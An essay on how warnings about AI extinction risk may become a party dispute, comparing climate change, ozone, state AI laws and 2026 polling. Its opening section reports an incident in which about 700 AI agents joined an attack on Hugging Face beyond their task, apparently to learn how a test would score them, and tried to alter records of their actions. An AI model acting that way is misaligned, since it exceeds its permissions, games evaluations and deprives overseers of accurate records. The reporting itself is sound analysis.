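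METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

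The public learned this largely because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The company announced the incident, discussed it at the Black Hat security conference and let three outside researchers work in its offices for six days. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates the researchers could examine, and it could remove confidential information from their report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

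METR published its report on 26 August. It admitted that while writing it, the researchers had kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, though it stood by its conclusions. This dependence on companies is a weakness of incidents as public warnings. Anyone can see a tornado, but outsiders may never learn what an AI agent does inside a company unless the company tells them.

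Even after the disclosure, most members of the August focus groups had never heard of the incident. The groups met before METR's report came out, so awareness may have grown since. Focus groups also cannot show what share of the country had heard of it.

### When an incident is small or ambiguous

Unlike an argument, an incident gives people something to picture, and they don't have to trust a forecaster to believe it happened. That may be partly why the story moved conservatives in the focus groups more than AI executives' warnings had. But an incident doesn't convince people that a proposed law would work.

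The facts of an incident can also fit more than one interpretation. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A sceptic could reply that the agents were cheating on a badly designed test and that OpenAI had failed to contain them.

How far an incident should change someone's mind depends on what each side expected beforehand. Suppose a listener thinks an alarmed view and a sceptical view are equally likely to be right. If such a break-in was 60% likely that year under the alarmed view and 20% likely under the sceptical one, the listener's confidence in the alarmed view should rise to 75%. If the sceptics also thought a break-in was 60% likely, because they expected companies to be careless, the listener's confidence should stay at 50%. Few people on either side had published such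 numbers, so each side could easily say afterwards that it had expected the event.

Investigators can settle some of these disputes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to find out whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address that cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time most of the public will have lost interest, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

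Minor incidents may reassure people. The break-in apparently did no permanent damage, so someone could reasonably conclude that the world can cope with rogue agents. After five or six such incidents, many people might stop paying attention, especially if campaigners had described each one as the start of a catastrophe. Mackie notes that the public already finds it hard to tell a near miss from a false alarm.

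Campaigners can reduce this risk by claiming no more than an incident shows. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI agents can cooperate against their makers' instructions and try to hide it. Having a remedy ready also helps. South Korea's officials knew after the MERS outbreak which rules had slowed them down. An AI incident is more likely to change the law if someone drafts a specific measure, such as compulsory incident reports, before public attention fades.

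## How a scientific warning becomes a party dispute

Whether people trust a warning can also depend on the party of the person who gives it. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) used Gallup polls to show that Republicans and Democrats worried about global warming almost equally in 1990. By March 2026, only 6% of Republicans worried about it a great deal, the lowest Republican figure Gallup has recorded, according to its *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The Democratic figure has averaged 69% since 2017.

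### How party cues work

A dispute of this kind usually starts when some politicians take up a warning and their opponents reject it or the proposed remedy. News reports then present the subject as a contest between the parties, so people who follow the news learn where their own party stands, and many adopt its position. Once that position has become a mark of loyalty, they treat contrary evidence as an attack from the other side.

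The best-known account of the middle steps is the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's model, a message changes someone's opinion only if the person hears and accepts it. People who follow politics closely hear more messages, but they are also better at recognising those from their opponents. If leaders of both parties agree, attentive people in both parties move in the same direction. If the leaders split along party lines, Zaller wrote, "the public's response will become ideological as well".

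When only Democratic leaders give a warning, Republicans who follow politics closely can end up less worried than those who don't. Suppose the warning reaches 80% of attentive Republicans and 20% of inattentive ones. If leaders of both parties give it and half of those who hear it accept it, it persuades 40% of the attentive group and 10% of the inattentive group. Now suppose only Democrats give it. Attentive Republicans recognise a Democratic cause, and only 5% of those who hear the warning accept it, which is 4% of the group. Inattentive Republicans often don't notice who is speaking. If 40% of those who hear the warning accept it, it persuades 8% of the group.

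In 2010, surveys found that Republicans who said they understood global warming well worried about it less than other Republicans, while Democrats who said so worried more than other Democrats. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) found much the same for education in ten years of Gallup polls. So teaching people about a danger can widen the gap between the parties if they also learn which side they are on. People with firm opinions may claim to understand a subject when they don't, which weakens this evidence. Jon Krosnick and colleagues also found the opposite when they polled Americans during the 1997 debate over the Kyoto climate treaty, where people who knew little relied most on their party.

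The news can spread party cues without explaining any science. In February 2015, the Republican senator Jim Inhofe brought a snowball into the Senate to cast doubt on global warming, and the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse answered with satellite maps. A viewer who could not follow the maps could still see which party each man belonged to. Politicians also respond to the news. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that members' statements about climate change varied with news stories and outside events.

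Presidents send especially strong cues. Frances Lee examined about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. On subjects with no obvious ideological side, such as space exploration, senators divided by party about a third of the time when the president took no position and more than half the time when the president did. Lee studied senators, not voters, but senators' votes are themselves a cue to voters.

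In the last step, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, people judge evidence by whether it supports what they want to believe. One voter's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but voicing the wrong opinion can lose that voter friends. People can also resist a warning without being biased. A Republican who thinks Democrats exaggerate every environmental danger has little reason to change their estimate of the risk when a Democrat raises another alarm.

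### Four decades of American opinion on climate

Environmental protection once had support from both parties. Guber (2017) reports in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that the Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 unanimously. In 1990, the House voted 401 to 25 for a bill to strengthen the Act. Inhofe, then a member of the House, co-sponsored the bill. The Republican senator Mitch McConnell voted for it, but in 2014 he promised to rein in the Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces the Act.

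Voters divided later than politicians did. The table uses Gallup's figures.

| Belief | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Warming is due mostly to human activity | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Between 1998 and 2008, the gap on the first question widened by 36 points, of which 30 came from Democrats becoming more convinced and six from Republicans becoming less convinced. The scientific evidence grew stronger over the same period, so Democrats may have been following the evidence, their leaders or both. It is harder to explain why Republicans did not move with them. Since 2008, Republicans have moved further than Democrats. Each poll questions a new sample, so some of the change may also come from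 people switching parties.

Guber combined worries about six environmental problems into a scale from 0 to 18, then held age, education, income, race and sex constant to check whether they explained the gap. A liberal Democrat still scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010. By then, the parties' supporters differed more over the environment than over any other national problem in Gallup's survey, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration, and global warming divided them most.

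### Who opened the gap

Researchers mostly agree that political leaders helped to divide the public, but they disagree about which leaders did most.

Some blame Democratic advocacy for the partisan divide over climate change. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, was the most famous person warning about it. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award in 2007, and later that year he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the United Nations' climate panel. Dunlap and colleagues write in *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S.* that public concern in 2008 reached its highest level since the late 1990s. But by 2010, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming had fallen from 77% to 59%, mainly because Republicans had become more sceptical.

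The best support for this explanation comes from Merkley and Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2020). They measured climate scepticism from nearly 200 polls and used software to analyse news coverage between 1986 and 2014. Changes in scepticism, even among Republican voters, were associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. An association over time cannot establish a cause, so they also tested party cues in an experiment on 3,000 Americans. They conclude that Republicans were reacting against the other party as well as following their own. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, adds that Republicans heard about the danger overwhelmingly from politicians whose other views they opposed.

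But worry about air and water pollution, which Gore's film was not about, fell in the same years as worry about global warming, as Guber points out. The recession probably reduced worry about all three. Democrats may also have spoken up most when Republicans were already fighting a climate bill, which would make Democratic speeches look more influential than they were.

Others put more weight on Republican leaders. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. Political messages would produce that difference, because politicians argued about climate far more than about evolution, but a general dislike of science would not. The comparison doesn't show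 whether the conservatives were copying Republicans or reacting against Democrats. By the 2012 election, however, Republican politicians had reason to fear disagreeing with their party on climate. When Mitt Romney, who became the party's presidential candidate, accepted the basic science, he was warned that this was "untenable for a Republican".

Companies and think tanks became involved earlier. Conservative groups feared that the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio would lead to international regulation. In the years before the Kyoto treaty of 1997, opponents attacked the science as well as the cost. Gore's film came almost a decade later, so it can't have started the dispute among leaders, though it may have spread it to voters. However, according to the Breakthrough Institute's essay, even mainstream conservative outlets gave a more mixed picture of the science than the usual story about industry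 propaganda suggests. But counting news stories misses donations and private briefings, which can change what politicians say.

A 2015 Pew Research Center survey found that people on the left were more likely than people on the right to call climate change a major threat in Australia, Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States. An American politician's film can hardly explain all of these divisions. Some conflict was likely wherever the remedy meant regulation and threatened a large fossil fuel industry.

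The most plausible account combines the three explanations. Industry and think tanks gave Republican politicians arguments and a reason to use them, and the politicians divided Congress. When a famous Democrat then made the subject prominent, Republican voters came to see it as a Democratic cause. If this is right, campaigners should worry more about whether nearly all the speakers come from one party than about how loudly they warn people. This does not mean Democrats should have kept quiet, since nobody knows whether silence would have produced any climate policy.

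### Why the ozone treaty did not divide the parties

Damage to the ozone layer did not become the same kind of party dispute, even though the danger was global and invisible, it came from profitable products, and the remedy was an international treaty. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. But in 1987 Ronald Reagan's administration helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and in 1988 the Senate approved it 83 to 0.

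Some of Reagan's officials resisted the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. If Reagan had agreed, Republicans would have heard from their own president that the treaty was an overreaction. Instead, Reagan, a conservative, supported the treaty, which Democrats already wanted.

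Industry also changed sides. DuPont, the largest producer, decided in 1986 to support international limits because it expected to sell substitutes and preferred one treaty to differing national rules. Fossil fuel companies had no comparable way to profit from climate policy. The remedy for ozone damage was also narrow, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and a family could keep its refrigerator until it wore out. Cutting carbon emissions affects how almost everyone travels, heats a home and earns a living. Finally, in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. This gave people something to picture, and the threat of skin cancer was easy to understand.

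One success cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. They also affected one another, since Reagan might have refused a treaty that DuPont opposed. Later events suggest that the order mattered too, because party conflict reached the ozone issue only after the law had given companies a reason to defend it. In 1995, the Republican congressman Tom DeLay tried to repeal the American ban on CFCs, and other Republicans questioned the science at a hearing. By then manufacturers had invested in substitutes, and the attempt failed.

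### How state legislators divided over AI

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) covers AI in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, before most voters had an opinion about it. The paper identifies four things that can trigger a party split: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

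In late 2021, 7,355 state legislators were invited to take a survey on AI, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states responded. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties agreed less on more specific questions. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

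Jacobson and colleagues then traced how legislators in three states argued over AI laws that passed.

| Law | Main subject of debate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Notice and consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment on AI in hiring | Racial bias | Some Republicans opposed |
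| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition in schools and policing | Several risks, including bias | Some Republicans in favour |

The Idaho bill shows how changing the argument can hold a coalition together. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, first wanted to require proof that the software was free of racial bias. Opponents denied that it was biased and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Chaney dropped the requirement and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the software worked. Every legislator could accept that, but the bill no longer required proof that the software was fair.

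The head of the bail industry's trade association also helped draft the bill. Bail companies lose business when software recommends releasing defendants without bail, so Republican legislators who listen to business had a reason to regulate. In Colorado's insurance debate, by contrast, business groups opposed civil rights and consumer groups, no academics testified, and the parties split. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, the police were divided, and only two witnesses spoke for the industry.

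The two Colorado bills differed in too many ways to show that academics calm party conflict. The survey may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of legislators responded and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they leave out bills that failed because of party conflict.

None of these laws addressed extinction risk, and the findings have mixed implications for warnings about it. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators cooperated more easily on new problems, such as loss of control over AI would be, than on old disputes about race or policing. But stopping a dangerous system would take stronger measures than requiring notices to job applicants. Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans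 may have accepted them to avoid stronger ones. If so, campaigners can infer little from a unanimous vote for transparency about how the same people would vote on licensing or a halt.

### Voters' theories about AI and jobs

Legislators' agreement would also be fragile if their voters already disagreed. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom they expected AI to help or harm. The paper appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026, but they ran the survey in November 2023, according to Caltech.

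The questions covered prices, product quality and hiring, and whether AI would help workers do their jobs or replace them. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who give similar patterns of answers. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this analysis produced four groups with different theories of AI's effects. One group expects AI to assist workers and lower prices. A significant part of the public expects it to hurt consumers and make workers' skills unnecessary. People who see AI as a threat tend to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

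These beliefs already partly followed party lines, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit them. Campaigners who start with jobs therefore risk drawing voters into an old argument about business and government. But a single survey can't show whether the party or the belief came first.

Voters may not simply copy politicians' views on AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found that the two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. However, local politicians are not party leaders, and Canadians may follow party cues less than Americans do.

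### Remedies that researchers have tested

Warning people about politicisation before they encounter it may help. Toby Bolsen and James Druckman tested this in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), using new energy technologies such as carbon nanotubes. Reading that scientists agreed about a technology's benefits increased support for it, but not when participants also read that politics influences scientific work and makes the evidence hard to trust. Some participants were also told to disregard such claims in this case because scientists really did agree. This statement worked well when it came before the politicised message. It was less effective as a correction afterwards, when it worked best among people whom the researchers had encouraged to form an accurate opinion.

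In a 2017 study by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, telling Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also saw a misleading petition, supposedly signed by thousands of dissenting scientists, nearly all of that gain disappeared. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, while a more detailed warning that explained what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

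Both methods depend on a scientific consensus, which makes them hard to use in warnings about extinction from AI. Experts disagree about that risk, so a campaigner who told people to ignore anyone who says so would be misleading them. An honest warning could say that experts differ widely about the danger, that politicians on both sides will probably claim more certainty than the evidence supports, and that a speaker's party is a poor guide to who is right. Nobody seems to have tested a warning like that.

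Whether people accept a warning also depends on the remedy proposed with it. In an experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014), Republicans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures together with a proposed solution. When the solution relied on the free market, 55% accepted the forecast, compared with 22% when it was government regulation. They were apparently judging the problem partly by what they would have to accept if it were real. For AI, this suggests that conservatives might take a warning more seriously if the proposed remedy were legal liability or security against China rather than a new federal agency. But a campaigner who thinks only a worldwide halt would work can't honestly offer something milder as the solution.

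Speakers from the listener's own party can also help. In a field experiment published in 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues showed Republicans in two competitive congressional districts a month of online advertisements about climate change. The speakers were people conservatives might trust, including a former Republican congressman and a retired Air Force general. Republicans' belief that warming is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points. That gain is modest next to the gap of more than 50 points between the parties, but they had already been divided for a generation. The same effort might achieve more on an issue where most people haven't yet heard their party's position.

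### How far the climate comparison holds for AI

AI shares several of the features that helped turn climate change into a party dispute. Few voters can check the claims themselves. Strong remedies would mean regulation, international agreements and large losses for powerful companies. The president has also sided against the warnings. With ozone, by contrast, a Republican president backed the treaty and the main manufacturer expected to sell the substitutes.

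Al Gore had no equally famous Republican beside him when he warned about climate change, but the people alarmed about AI include Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley on the right. A Republican who hears about the danger from Bannon has little reason to think of it as a Democratic cause. This protection against a party split would weaken if Republican critics fell silent to support their president, or if news reports quoted mostly Democrats.

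The AI industry is also divided in a way that the oil industry was not, since some of the warnings come from inside it. That makes the warnings harder to dismiss as attacks by people who dislike business, but more likely to be called advertising, an accusation that climate scientists rarely faced.

AI differs most from climate change in how much the experts agree. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so when the parties disagree about it, at least one of them is badly wrong. AI experts disagree about whether superintelligence would cause extinction, so someone who doubts it may be following a party, but may equally have read the arguments and found them unconvincing. A growing gap between the parties would show that party loyalty was influencing beliefs about AI, but not which party was closer to the truth.

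American politicians fought over climate for about a decade before voters divided clearly by party, and the parties had more moderates then. Today's parties disagree about almost everything, so their supporters may divide over AI much faster. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to activate familiar divisions "the same way trade and immigration did". But those divisions can shift, as they did on trade. Republican leaders promoted free trade for decades, then Trump campaigned for tariffs and many Republican voters changed their minds. A future Republican leader who feared AI could move the party's voters in the same way, regardless of what the current president tells them.

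## September 2026: the warnings, the "hoax" reply and what voters thought

In September 2026 Americans heard a warning from inside the AI industry that AI could cause human extinction. Within about a week, their president flatly denied it. If voters take their beliefs about AI risk from party leaders, those beliefs should then have split along party lines.

### From a resignation to a White House memo

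Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in the week of 7 September, warning that AI could kill everyone before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10% within ten years, publicly agreed. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk soon called for slower development. These company leaders had evidence beyond one researcher's opinion, because AI agents had recently hacked several outside companies.

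Trump replied on Monday 14 September with a barrage of social media posts. He listed fear of AI as a hoax alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles that day and told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

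The list matters more than the insults because a voter who already thinks climate change is a hoax can see from it where Trump's supporters are supposed to stand on AI, without learning anything about the subject.

Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and he said that slowing down would waste America's lead over China. Many people who take AI risk seriously share the worry about China. The question about executives is fair too, but an executive who fears being overtaken can still want a rule that binds every company.

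Trump's adviser David Sacks had already made similar claims, blaming a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials. He and the co-hosts of a popular technology podcast suggested that the new warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. By 16 September, Hallas reported, Sacks was suggesting that someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation. A financial motive would not make the warnings false, but by mentioning Biden officials, Sacks linked them to the Democrats.

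Trump chose instead to leave safety to the companies. That month he announced an understanding with technology leaders on voluntary safeguards, which he called "morally binding", according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. At a summit with technology companies, he also signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), 59% of Americans said they had heard only a little or nothing about it.

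In the week of 21 September, a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who does not work there, claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and mocked its concern for animal welfare as putting "shrimp over families". The adviser listed Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei says he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

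The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without tying them directly to Amodei, and mentions the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. These references give conservatives reasons to dislike the people who say AI is dangerous, but have no bearing on whether it is.

### Politicians who did not fit the pattern

Trump had not always dismissed the subject. In May, White House officials announced that he was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 77% of the 750 Republican voters surveyed supported the plan. In June, Trump signed an order asking AI developers to cooperate voluntarily.

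Between June and September the evidence of danger grew, mainly because of the summer's hacks, but Trump's rhetoric moved away from it as the November elections approached. This shift makes the charge of weaponisation more plausible than September's posts alone would. It does not prove the charge, because someone can want tests for cyberattacks and still think an AI takeover is nonsense.

Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Senator Josh Hawley had co-sponsored a bill to require tests for loss of control, and Steve Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly the day after Trump's posts. Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump was heading for a fight with Congress as well as with industry leaders.

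The Democrats were not united behind AI safety. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that they were stressing the urgency of the issue without agreeing on what to do. That could mean they wanted an election issue more than a law, or that they sincerely disagreed. The clearest attempt to use AI for Democratic gain is Blue Rose Research's video script, which makes a baseless forecast of mass unemployment. But the script is about jobs, not extinction, and it came from a consultancy. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic over extinction, but the people who started it that month worked at AI companies.

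Those companies had critics in both parties. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and was ruder about their views on AI safety. Bannon and Bernie Sanders had both attacked the industry at the Assembly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

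Amodei may have been a poor target for the White House memo. In an early October Navigator Research poll, 83% of Americans said they weren't familiar with him. Musk, who had also called for a slowdown, was much better known. More Americans disliked than liked him, but among Republicans his favourable ratings exceeded his unfavourable ones by 31 points. If Republicans hear that someone they like has given the same warning, attacking Amodei does nothing to discredit it.

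### How worried voters were

Large majorities thought the danger might be real. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll, published on 16 September, in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In a Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned.

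Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could honestly answer these questions by calling it a real possibility and saying they were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

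The month's best poll for comparing the parties came from the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. They questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, from a panel that recruits people at random instead of letting them volunteer. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Most supporters of each party thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control.

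YouGov found a similar gap when it asked how serious the risks were. In its survey of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

So the parties' supporters largely shared an aim, but Republicans were less alarmed, saw less urgency and gave more weight to China. In the Politico poll, the public was split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", wording that doesn't mention falling behind other countries.

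Politico had already mentioned China in a May poll question, reported in *Poll* (2026). It asked people to choose between safe, well-regulated AI, even if that let China develop faster, and rapid development with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. Campaigners will overestimate Republican support for a slowdown if they quote only questions that leave out China, while opponents who quote only the others may underestimate support for ordinary safety rules, which the United States could adopt without losing its lead.

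Most voters also said that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough and that they wanted new regulations, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October and summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). That result covers all voters together, so there could still be a wide gap between the parties. For example, if 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans agreed with a statement, and the parties were equal in size, 60% of their supporters would agree with it.

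### Why two polls disagreed about which party gained

The *New York Times* and Siena published a poll on 15 September in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. AI was the only subject in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports published *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on interviews with 1,074 likely voters on 16, 17 and 20 September. Rasmussen said Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI and that 64% of voters thought the government needed to regulate it, up from 61% in March.

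Most of the apparent conflict comes from reading a tie as a Republican lead. A poll's published margin of error applies to a single percentage, and the margin on the difference between two percentages is nearly twice as large. In a simple random sample of 1,000 voters, a Republican lead of 42% to 40% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a Republican lead of about eight points to a Democratic lead of about four.

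The polls' dates also differ. The *Times*/Siena poll appeared on the morning after Trump's posts, so its interviewers had almost certainly finished before most people heard about them. Rasmussen began polling two days after the posts. Trump may have reduced support for his party on AI that week. Rasmussen's results usually favour Republicans more than other pollsters' do, so a partisan slant is unlikely to explain its finding.

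The answer options probably matter more than either of these. Some polls let voters say they have no view of the parties on AI, while others make them choose a party.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Republicans | Democrats | Neither, both or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March | 20% | 19% | 57% said neither or no difference |
| Fox News | 17–20 April | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| *New York Times*/Siena | published 15 September | 42% | 40% | 18% |
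| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | 23% | 32% | 44% |

In NBC's poll, voters trusted neither party to handle AI, with 33% saying neither was better and another 24% seeing no difference between them (Smith, 2026). Seven weeks later, a Fox News poll made respondents choose a party, and almost nobody was undecided (Fox News, 2026). A forced choice mostly measures which party people prefer in general. In Fox's poll, 84% of Republicans picked their own party, and Democrats came out ahead partly because independents preferred them by 54% to 46%.

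Navigator, which advises progressives on their messages, asked about "Trump and Republicans" on one side and just Democrats on the other. That wording probably helps the Democrats, because Trump's handling of AI is unpopular. AP-NORC let people answer "neither" or "both equally", and about four in ten Americans said neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI.

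On this evidence, voters in September did not see either party as clearly better on AI. When Navigator asked a similar question about immigration, only 20% chose neither party or were unsure. Voters who cannot say which party is better on AI have not yet learned a party line on it, so campaigners have some time before the issue becomes partisan.

### Seven points on safety, 36 on the president

One poll shows how the apparent division depends on the question asked. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, immediately after Trump's posts.

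| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise safety in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Think Trump prioritises innovation | 63% | 42% | 21 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 |
| Approve of Trump as president | 4% | 77% | 73 |

The results sheet does not name a pollster or a sponsor. Its layout and wording closely match those of FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) also describes a sample "fielded over web panels". All three groups campaign for stricter AI policy and may have used the same contractor or template, so the format doesn't show which of them, if any, paid for this poll. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, but that was a different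 poll, in June. The unknown sponsor is a reason to treat the absolute figures cautiously. Comparisons between questions are more reliable because the same people answered all of them.

The gap on safety may not exist at all. For two groups with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the margin of error on the gap is:

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Suppose the sample contained 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans. The formula then gives a margin of 6.3 points for the safety question. But the pollster weighted the answers to match the electorate, which makes the results less precise. The stated margin for the whole sample is 4.0 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. Raising the 6.3 in the same proportion gives about 8 points, so the 7-point gap could be due to chance. The 36-point gap has a margin of about 7 points by the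 same method, so that division is real.

Republicans may have agreed with Democrats about AI less than their answers suggest, and loyalty may not be the only reason they backed Trump. Many saw no conflict between safety and Trump. When asked what he prioritised, 28% of Republicans said safety and 30% were unsure. The safety question also mentioned no law, price or foreign rival, so someone who would oppose every bill in Congress could still say that safety comes first.

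The 36-point approval gap is misleading in another way. Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI at about half the rate they approved of him as president, but few disapproved, and about 42% were not sure. The gap between the parties in disapproval was 68 points, because nearly all Democrats had made up their minds. If the undecided Republicans come to see AI as they see the rest of Trump's presidency, the approval gap will roughly double even if no Democrats change their position.

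That uncertainty also suggests that many Republicans had not taken in Trump's message by 16 September, so this poll is poor evidence that Republicans heard it and rejected it.

### Whether the gap had grown

The year before the September figures, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been more likely to worry since 2021, but that the difference had vanished by June 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults that October for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and found that almost equal shares of both parties' supporters considered AI very risky for society. Gallup found broad support in 2025 for keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

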